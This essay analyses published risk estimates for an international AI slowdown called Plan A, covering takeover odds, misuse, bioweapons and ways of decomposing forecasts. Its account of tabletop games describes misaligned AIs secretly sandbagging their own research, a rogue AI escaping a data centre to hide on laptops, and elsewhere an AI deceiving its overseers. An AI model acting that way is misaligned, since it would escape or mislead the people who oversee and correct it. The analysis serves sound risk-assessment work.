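Lifland gives Plan A a 42% chance of a great future. Takeover accounts for 28 of the missing 58 points, and something else accounts for the other 30 or so (the split is approximate because both of his figures are medians). That remainder is twice as large as under AI 2040's Plan D, the unrestrained race, where he gives a 25% chance of avoiding takeover and a 10% chance of a great future. More futures escape takeover under Plan A, so there are more that people can still spoil, and the larger remainder doesn't mean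 that a slowdown makes people behave worse.

On Lifland's numbers, the chance of a great future if there is no AI takeover is 40% after a race (10/25) and 58% after Plan A (42/72). That improvement is modest compared with the change in the chance of avoiding takeover, which nearly triples from 25% to 72%. These estimates therefore suggest that the slowdown reduces the risk from misaligned AI much more than the risk from human conduct.

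*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts the bad outcomes into overlapping categories: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and concentration of power in a few hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can later correct it. This could happen without anyone acting maliciously, for example if people told their AI assistants to keep them faithful to a religion or a party, and others copied them to prove their own loyalty.

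Governments could do the same on a larger scale. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that each country will probably either build its own values into its aligned AIs or let companies and individuals choose. An autocracy that took part could make its ideology permanent, including in whatever share of space it settled. Other futures in the gap would be pleasant but wasteful, like the one Greenblatt thinks would achieve only 10–20% of its potential.

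Greenblatt's estimates can be used to divide the 30-point gap roughly into catastrophes and disappointments. He puts the risk of takeover at about 35% and the risk of any AI catastrophe at about 50%, so at least 15 of the 65 points without a takeover, or 23%, are catastrophic. The same share of Lifland's 72% would be about 17 points, which leaves 13 for disappointments. But Greenblatt's figures average over many scenarios with an AI race, where a power grab is probably easier. If Plan A halved the risk of catastrophe without a takeover, about 8 points would be catastrophic and 22 disappointing. The risk of a catastrophe that people cause without a takeover, $m$, would then be between about 8% and 17%. Even 8% is higher than the 7% risk of takeover that Greenblatt estimates under his own Plan A.

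### Terrorists, criminals and biological weapons

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that misuse is the least worrying of his five dangers, but he means only misuse by "weak actors", such as terrorists, criminals and small rogue states. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines misuse more broadly, as any existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than from an autonomous AI. That would include a president's coup, and misuse is not a small part of the problem under this definition.

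He is fairly relaxed about weak actors because their opponents will usually have more money and better AI. Biological weapons may be an exception. A single terrorist with a good enough pathogen could do enormous harm, while defenders would have to detect it, develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people. Better AI wouldn't necessarily make up for the defenders' harder task.

In 2025, AI companies were already taking precautions against people using their models to make biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In a small trial run by the company, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and their plans scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only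 the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus.

Carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one. In 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. About 5% of the people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible. The trial is good evidence that practical skill was a serious obstacle in mid-2025, when it took place. It is much weaker evidence about the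 AI of late 2026, and weaker still about Plan A's 2030s, when robots would be cheap and plentiful and might be able to do the laboratory work that most of the novices could not.

A slowdown gives defenders time to build vaccine factories, install better air filters in public buildings and set up a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, all of which take years even if a very clever AI designs them. Kokotajlo calls this approach defensive accelerationism, which means investing heavily in protection so that the world can survive terrorists who have AI. Alexander adds that governments would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, where every party to the deal could watch for bioweapons and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise).

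But a slowdown also gives attackers time. From 2035 to 2040, people around the world could use AI as good as the best human experts, including in virology. Plan A relies on training these systems to refuse dangerous requests. The AI Futures Project also wants dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders, which would let a terrorist choose the system that refuses least reliably.

The trained weights would stay private, so nobody could download a leading system and train away its refusals. That protection would weaken as training became cheaper. A small group could use the published methods to improve an older model whose weights were already public, or eventually to train its own. Kokotajlo admits that because he put misuse last on his list, his answer on it is even less satisfying than his answers on the other four dangers.

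The remaining risk from people depends heavily on whether defence improves faster than attack. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.2% in the first year of a ten-year slowdown.

| What happens to the yearly chance | Chance in the tenth year | Chance of an attack within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| It halves every two years | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| It stays the same | 0.2% | 2% |
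| It doubles every two years | 4.5% | 14% |

In the first case, biological attacks barely change the total risk. In the last case, they add twice Greenblatt's 7%, and most of the danger comes in the final years, when Plan A would hold AI at expert level.

In a race, by contrast, the same abilities would arrive within about a year, before anyone could build much protection, although the period before superintelligence would also be short. A complete halt would have an advantage over Plan A because it would keep attackers close to today's AI while defenders prepared. Defenders would also lack better AI, but many useful measures need construction and money more than new science.

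### War and the seizure of power

War could enter the estimates in two places. If a war ended the deal and the renewed race led to a takeover, the outcome would belong in $R$, the risk of misaligned takeover. If a nuclear war destroyed civilisation first, it would belong in $m$. Adding an allowance for war to a takeover estimate therefore risks counting the first case twice.

Kokotajlo expects a race to make war more likely because one country would gain so much power so quickly. Russia's leaders, for example, might fear that American AI would find a counter to their nuclear weapons within months, and feel they had to act while the weapons still worked. Plan A weakens this motive by letting other countries catch up. Each year of growth under the deal also gives them more to lose if the deal fails. Kokotajlo thinks this mostly prevents the extra risk of war that superintelligence would bring,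 but it leaves the ordinary causes of war in place.

Rapid growth could also be dangerous in itself. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, enough to crush its rival. The plan therefore limits growth as well as AI capability. A treaty that controlled only AI would leave this risk in $m$.

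Kokotajlo worries more about a seizure of power than about war. A company that controlled the best AI could subtly bias what it told millions of voters, and a government with a robot army would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. He thinks Plan A makes both less likely. When progress is slow, a company six months behind is still a serious competitor, whereas a six-month lead could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. If companies publish how they train their systems, it is also harder to make one secretly loyal to a chief executive or a president.

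He doesn't think this is sufficient. He promises only that power would be less concentrated than under the racing plans, and says a complete halt might do better. One of the Plan A games ended in a dictatorship even though the AIs were aligned. Some of the plan's technology could help a dictator. For example, AI-designed lie detectors would let voters test politicians, but a ruler could use them to find disloyal officials and potential whistleblowers.

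Job losses would also weaken ordinary people's influence over their governments. States usually have to care about their citizens because they need them to pay taxes and serve in the army. Once only 8% of Americans had jobs, the government would need the rest much less. The citizen's dividend would give them money, and Kokotajlo argues that it would spread economic power too. But the dividend would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever controlled the payments, whereas an employer pays a salary because they need the work. People would have to keep their political power by other means, and Kokotajlo hopes that honest AI advisers would help them notice when they were losing it.

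Plan A's last defence against coups and nuclear war is to take some decisions away from people. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments would give them the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Elected leaders would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This lowers $m$ but makes mistakes about alignment more dangerous, because AIs that only seemed aligned would control the missiles.

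### The dangers that build up while people wait

Alexander argues that while people delay superintelligence to work on alignment, other dangers accumulate, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, mirror life, falling fertility and increasingly dysfunctional politics. Aligned superintelligence might protect people from all of these. As the delay goes on, the risk from AI falls and the risk from everything else rises, until "eventually they meet in the middle" and people have waited too long. He expects this to take decades rather than centuries. He also thinks this consideration alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the fragility of the deal or the threat of covert projects would.

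The right length depends on how quickly research lowers the AI risk. Suppose that superintelligence built today has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that each year of research removes a fifth of whatever risk is left. Suppose also that other catastrophes have a yearly probability $b$, which stays the same, and that the agreement can't collapse. After $t$ years,

$$\text{AI risk} = 40\% \times 0.8^{t}, \qquad \text{accumulated background risk} = 1-(1-b)^{t}.$$

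The table shows two different limits for several illustrative values of $b$.

| Yearly background risk | Delay that gives the lowest total risk | Delay at which the added background risk equals the AI risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 years | about 510 years |
| 0.5% | 13 years | about 100 years |
| 1% | 10 years | about 50 years |

The last column shows when waiting has lost all its benefit. With a background risk of 0.5% a year, a century of research would reduce the AI risk almost to zero, but by then the chance of some other catastrophe would be about 40%, as large as the AI risk that the research had removed. After 13 years, the AI risk would be about 2% and the accumulated background risk about 6%, for a total of roughly 8%.

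The best time to stop waiting therefore comes long before the two amounts are equal. The middle column applies Carlsmith's test, which compares the risk each extra year adds with the risk it removes. Alexander's phrase could also mean stopping when the accumulated background risk overtakes the *remaining* AI risk. In the 0.5% case, that would happen during the tenth year, when three more years of delay would still make people safer.

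Choosing $b$ is difficult because the disasters have to be comparable. Humanity could probably rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a billion people, but not after extinction. People would have many years to correct falling fertility. Someone who is mainly concerned about humanity's long-term future should therefore use a much lower $b$ than someone who counts every disaster that kills a large part of the present population. The first person might use 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophes, and would find that a 20-year delay is best.

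Misuse complicates this calculation for Plan A, because $b$ must also include the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic while expert-level AI is in public use. If that risk raised $b$ from 0.1% to 1%, the best delay would fall from 20 years to 10. Better biological defences would therefore also help with alignment, by giving the research more time to succeed. If expert-level AI instead helped to prevent pandemics and wars, $b$ could fall during the pause.

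Alexander expects $b$ to fall sharply when trustworthy AIs take control of the nuclear weapons. Going too slowly would then be much less risky, so people need to hurry only until they have AIs they can trust with those weapons.

### Which estimates include these dangers

Most published estimates of the remaining risk leave out risks from people. The 7% from Greenblatt (2025) and the 19–30% from AI 2040 cover only AI takeover.

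| Estimate | Misuse, war and power grabs | Background dangers during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's 7% | Only if they lead to a takeover | Only if they lead to a takeover |
| AI 2040 authors' 19–30%, including Lifland's 28% | Only if they lead to a takeover | Only if they lead to a takeover |
| Kokotajlo's 15% for "total catastrophe" | Probably at least some | Unclear |
| Lifland's 58% chance of missing a great future | Yes, if they prevent a great future | Yes, if they prevent a great future |

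Lifland's 58% is the broadest figure and includes mildly disappointing outcomes, so it is far too high to use as the risk of catastrophe.

Kokotajlo's 15% seems to cover more than takeover, because he gave it during a discussion of the concentration of power, just after the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked why he supported Plan A when its social effects could be so bad. He introduced the figure as something that "we say" and added that different people have different answers, so he may have been recalling a number from the team's discussions rather than giving a careful estimate of his own.

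Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 28%. Adding roughly 8 to 17 points for catastrophes that people cause brings the total to 36–45%, two to three times Kokotajlo's 15%. Someone who accepted both that total and Kokotajlo's figure would have to believe that most of these takeovers and human-caused catastrophes would fall short of a total catastrophe.

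## How far can these estimates be trusted and compared?

Every estimate of the remaining risk is a personal judgement. Greenblatt and Lifland couldn't calculate their numbers from past cases, because no government has slowed AI under a treaty and there has never been an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project compares forecasting the effects of its plan to planning how to fight a third world war, and says that past cases offer even less guidance for forecasting the plan's effects.

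In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI takes control at 10–20% and calls this a "wild guess". He thinks nearly all experts could accept that the chance is more than 1% and less than 99%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he also told CNN that people who give such probabilities are only reporting a gut feeling.

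These estimates come from gut feelings, but a person's gut feelings about two plans can still be informative about how they compare, even if neither number is accurate. Lifland, for example, trusts his ranking of the plans more than his percentages. A mistake about treaties could change that ranking because it would mainly affect Plan A, whereas a mistake about alignment would affect every plan. But if a treaty collapse raises the risk of takeover from 10% to 75%, Plan A would be as dangerous as AI 2040's Plan B only if Lifland had underestimated the chance of collapse by about 34 percentage points.

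### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "doom" can refer to very different outcomes. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four. In extinction, nobody is left. In near-extinction, the population stays drastically smaller for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people much freedom in their own lives. The paper counts only the first three as doom. Loss of control is the closest of the four to what Greenblatt and AI 2040 estimate.

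*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a broader range of dangers, including war, misuse and lasting authoritarian rule. The table shows how four possible futures would count under each definition.

| Outcome | Misaligned takeover | Doom, excluding mere loss of control | Loss of control, misuse, war or authoritarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
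| AI systems seize power but leave people free in daily life | Yes | No | Yes |
| A president uses obedient AI to become a permanent dictator | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Terrorists use AI to make a virus from which humanity never recovers | No | Yes | Yes |

Two people who agree completely about what will happen can still give different risk estimates if they define catastrophe differently. For example, if a third of takeovers left people free in daily life, Lifland's 28% risk of takeover would include only about a 19% risk of doom as the philosophers define it.

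Estimates also depend on how long a period they cover. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 0.5% over five years and about 95% over 3,000. An estimate that covers only the period until superintelligence arrives safely should therefore be much lower than one that also covers the centuries afterwards.

### How well governments carry out the plan

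Lifland's 28% is for a middling attempt at Plan A, but the AI 2040 story describes a much better one. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the story's America "makes only good choices", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. The AI Futures Project presents the American policy as a recommendation and predicts only its effects. Readers who take the story's ending as the typical result of signing a deal will therefore be too optimistic.

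Alexander expects readers to doubt that a real government would have the political will for all of this. The scenario addresses this doubt by having AI forecasters advise voters and politicians, who then choose better policies. The quality of later decisions therefore depends partly on the success of earlier ones. A government that handled the first years badly might never get AI advisers that people trusted, and would probably keep making mistakes.

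A detailed story can also make success seem more likely to its readers, because people often find detailed stories more believable than vague ones, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan, predicts that the scenario will make the future look more understandable and relatable than it will be. If so, real regulators would face stranger problems than the ones in the story.

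The AI Futures Project expects detail to have the opposite effect on people who write plans. It recommends "scenario scrutiny", or trying to write a plausible story in which a policy succeeds, because authors who do this usually find the policy less likely to work than they thought. Greenblatt's estimate did rise from 7% to about 19% after he helped work out a specific plan, though he may also have changed what he was estimating. Writing a scenario probably corrects for problems its authors can imagine, but it can't correct for others.

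### How many independent opinions are there?

AI 2040 has six authors, but their estimates are worth fewer than six independent opinions. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With six forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.2, so consulting all six would be little better than consulting one. Nobody has measured the correlation among these authors, but after a year of shared work it is presumably high.

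The wider circle of organisations in this debate is also small, and their staff overlap. On its *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project lists a researcher who used to work on AI safety at MIRI and a chief operating officer who co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The six authors give different estimates for a race despite their similar backgrounds, but they share assumptions that many outsiders reject, especially that superintelligence is likely to come soon and to be enormously powerful. The people most likely to give very different figures for Plan A, such as the pessimist Nate Soares and the sceptic Timothy B. Lee, have criticised it without giving figures. Including their estimates would make the published range wider and more informative.

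### Which worlds agree to slow down

Governments might adopt a slowdown because AI had frightened them, in which case the world would probably be more dangerous than average, or because they were unusually competent, in which case it would probably be safer.

The same set of numbers can show both effects. Imagine two equally likely kinds of world. In one, a slowdown would leave a 40% risk of takeover, and in the other it would leave 5%. If some outside power imposed a slowdown on every world, the average risk would be 22.5%. In practice, some worlds are more likely than others to choose one. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of each kind of world, $a_i$ the chance that it adopts a slowdown, and $r_i$ the risk that would then remain. The risk given adoption is

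$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i a_i r_i}{\sum_i \pi_i a_i}.$$

| Why the two kinds of world differ | Adoption where the risk is 40% | Adoption where the risk is 5% | Risk given adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link between danger and adoption | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Alignment is harder in one, and its warning signs frighten governments into a deal | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Governments are more competent in one, and competent governments are likelier to sign | 5% | 30% | 10% |

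The slowdown has the same benefit in all three rows, which differ only in the reason for adopting it. Even so, the conditional risk ranges from 10% to 35%, a wider range than that of the published estimates. Both effects could also occur together and partly cancel out.

No author states what they assumed had led to the deal. A forecaster who imagines a deal in 2029 has to imagine some reason for it, and two forecasters may imagine different ones. The assumed reason matters a lot to someone who multiplies the risk by the chance of adoption to see how much danger comes from worlds with a deal. It matters less to a president deciding whether to sign, who already knows what AI has done so far and can ask what a slowdown would achieve from there.

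### A hundred simulated futures

The AI Futures Project's roughly 100 tabletop exercises offer another kind of evidence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that most start a few months before AI automates AI research, in the world of *AI 2027* or a version of it set between 2028 and 2030. Players are asked to act as they think their character really would. A game usually has six or seven turns and covers about a year.

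These games tend to go badly. The United States and China race each other, American companies race each other, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other governments notice late that they are about to lose their power. The public is angry but achieves little. By the end, superintelligent AIs could easily take over if they wanted to, because people have encouraged them to improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more.

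The person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. If they are, the humans survive and the fight is over who controls the AIs. If not, the game often ends in a takeover. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they didn't think they could align their successors and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. In another, misaligned AIs secretly slowed their own research because they couldn't work out how to make the next generation loyal even to themselves.

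Leaders sometimes reverse course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. Three or four games ended in nearly the same position, with most of the world's data centres closed under an international agreement and a consortium working out how to start again slowly and openly. Meanwhile, the United States, China or both had a small covert project, and a rogue AI was hiding on one collection of laptops after another.

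Kokotajlo doesn't think it is obvious who would win from there, and the organisers ran out of time before they could find out. The rogue AI is the smartest mind on the planet, but it has very little compute and needs people to protect it from the police. The consortium has nearly all the compute, but its many members are frightened and have trouble coordinating. The selection effect applies to these games because the rogue AI was the reason for the slowdown.

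The ten or so games that started from an informal agreement on Plan A went much better on average, although the players still had to negotiate the details and decide whether to go through with it. Kokotajlo described about three that failed:

- In roughly two games, research stalled, a new administration restarted the race, and misaligned AIs took over.
- In another game, the US president used aligned AIs to become a dictator, although Europe, other powers and many Americans tried to stop this.

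Three failures in ten games are weak evidence for a 30% risk. Even if the games were a fair sample of possible futures, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, a range that includes nearly every published estimate of the remaining risk.

The games also aren't a fair sample. The person playing the AIs chooses whether they are aligned, so the result can't be evidence about how likely alignment is. The organisers choose the starting point and the rules, and some of the early games were part of the research for *AI 2027*, which helps explain why the games often resemble it. The comparison between the two kinds of game is also weak because players in the Plan A games began with two governments that already wanted to cooperate. Some of the improvement may be due to that goodwill, which a real president would have to create.

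Games are better at finding ways for a plan to fail. One of the games in which research stalled showed how a government could keep the part of Plan A that limits compute, drop the part that opens up the research, and waste the years it had gained. An author thinking alone might have missed that. The AI Futures Project compares its scenario work to the US military's detailed planning for a war over Taiwan. The comparison is apt because such planning can expose a weakness without showing how likely a war is.

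### Multiplying the chances that protections fail

Cappelen and colleagues try to make the guess more orderly by dividing it into parts. They describe four "survival stories", or ways that humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

1. Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
2. Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
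4. Some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these protections fail. The risk is therefore calculated by estimating the chance that each one fails, assuming that the earlier ones have already failed, and multiplying the four results. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. A ninefold difference in the chance that each protection works thus changes the estimated risk by a factor of more than 6,500.

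In the philosophers' second story, a ban protects humanity for thousands of years. Plan A is supposed to end in superintelligence, so it doesn't fit that story. Anyone applying their method to Plan A should therefore assume that the first two protections are gone and multiply only the chances for the last two. The table does this for five sets of illustrative chances from the paper.

| Outlook | Chance that alignment works | Chance that oversight works if alignment fails | Risk with all four protections | Risk with only the last two |
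|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Hopeful mainly about alignment | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Hopeful mainly about a ban | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

The moderate optimist's 25% falls within AI 2040's range, but it doesn't confirm those estimates, because the 50% chances behind it are only illustrations and weren't chosen with a ten-year slowdown in mind. The risk is also sensitive to the chances chosen. If alignment and oversight are equally likely to work, a 28% risk means that each has a 47% chance of working, while a 7% risk means that each has a 74% chance, and hardly anyone could say with confidence which of those is right.

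The method improves on a single guess because it makes optimists explain what will save humanity. The philosophers point out that a disaster story sounds less speculative once someone has to tell a survival story in as much detail. In their example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must still believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time if it does arrive. Under Plan A, where people intend to build such AI, the requirement rises to 95%.

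But the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the problem. Adding a fifth protection with a 50% chance of working halves the risk, so a long enough list of protections can make almost any danger look small. The protections may also fail together. If alignment fails because an AI has learned to deceive people, it may also deceive the people and AIs who oversee it. If this lowered the moderate optimist's chance that oversight works from 50% to 20%, the risk with only the last two protections would rise from 25% to 40%.

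Some parts of a slowdown also can't substitute for one another. Honest AI researchers are of little use if a covert project reaches superintelligence first, and a lasting treaty doesn't help if regulators approve a dangerous system. Four independent protections that each work 90% of the time leave a 0.01% risk if any one of them is enough, but a 34% risk if all four have to work. Plan A combines both arrangements. Control is a backup for alignment, for instance, but the treaty and the regulators both have to work. Two forecasters who agree on how likely each part is to work could therefore reach very different totals if they disagree about which parts can back up others.

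### Estimates that don't assume a slowdown

Most estimates that reach the news are unconditional, meaning they give the overall chance of disaster without assuming any particular government action. Axios collected several in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, Elon Musk about 20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

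The same month, the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he said most people could die. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. A change of mind like his is a reason to date every estimate, including those for a slowdown.

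Comparing one person's unconditional estimate with another's conditional one can give the absurd result that a treaty increases risk. Amodei's 10–25% is lower than Lifland's 28% for takeover under Plan A, but Lifland believes a treaty would make the world less dangerous. His figure is higher because he expects much more danger than Amodei does, with or without a treaty.

Comparisons make more sense between estimates from the same person. Anyone who thinks a slowdown would be safer than the alternatives must put the risk after a slowdown below the overall risk. So if Musk thinks a slowdown would help, his estimate for a world with a slowdown should be below his overall 20%. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates fit this pattern, at 7% under his Plan A and about 35% overall.

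Some estimates that look unconditional also depend on a condition stated in the question. For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, a panel of experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. The question covered only 2025 to 2030, and the experts were told to assume "Business as Usual", in which governments and organisations continue their existing practices. Their answers therefore exclude a new slowdown agreement and almost everything that Plan A predicts for the 2030s.
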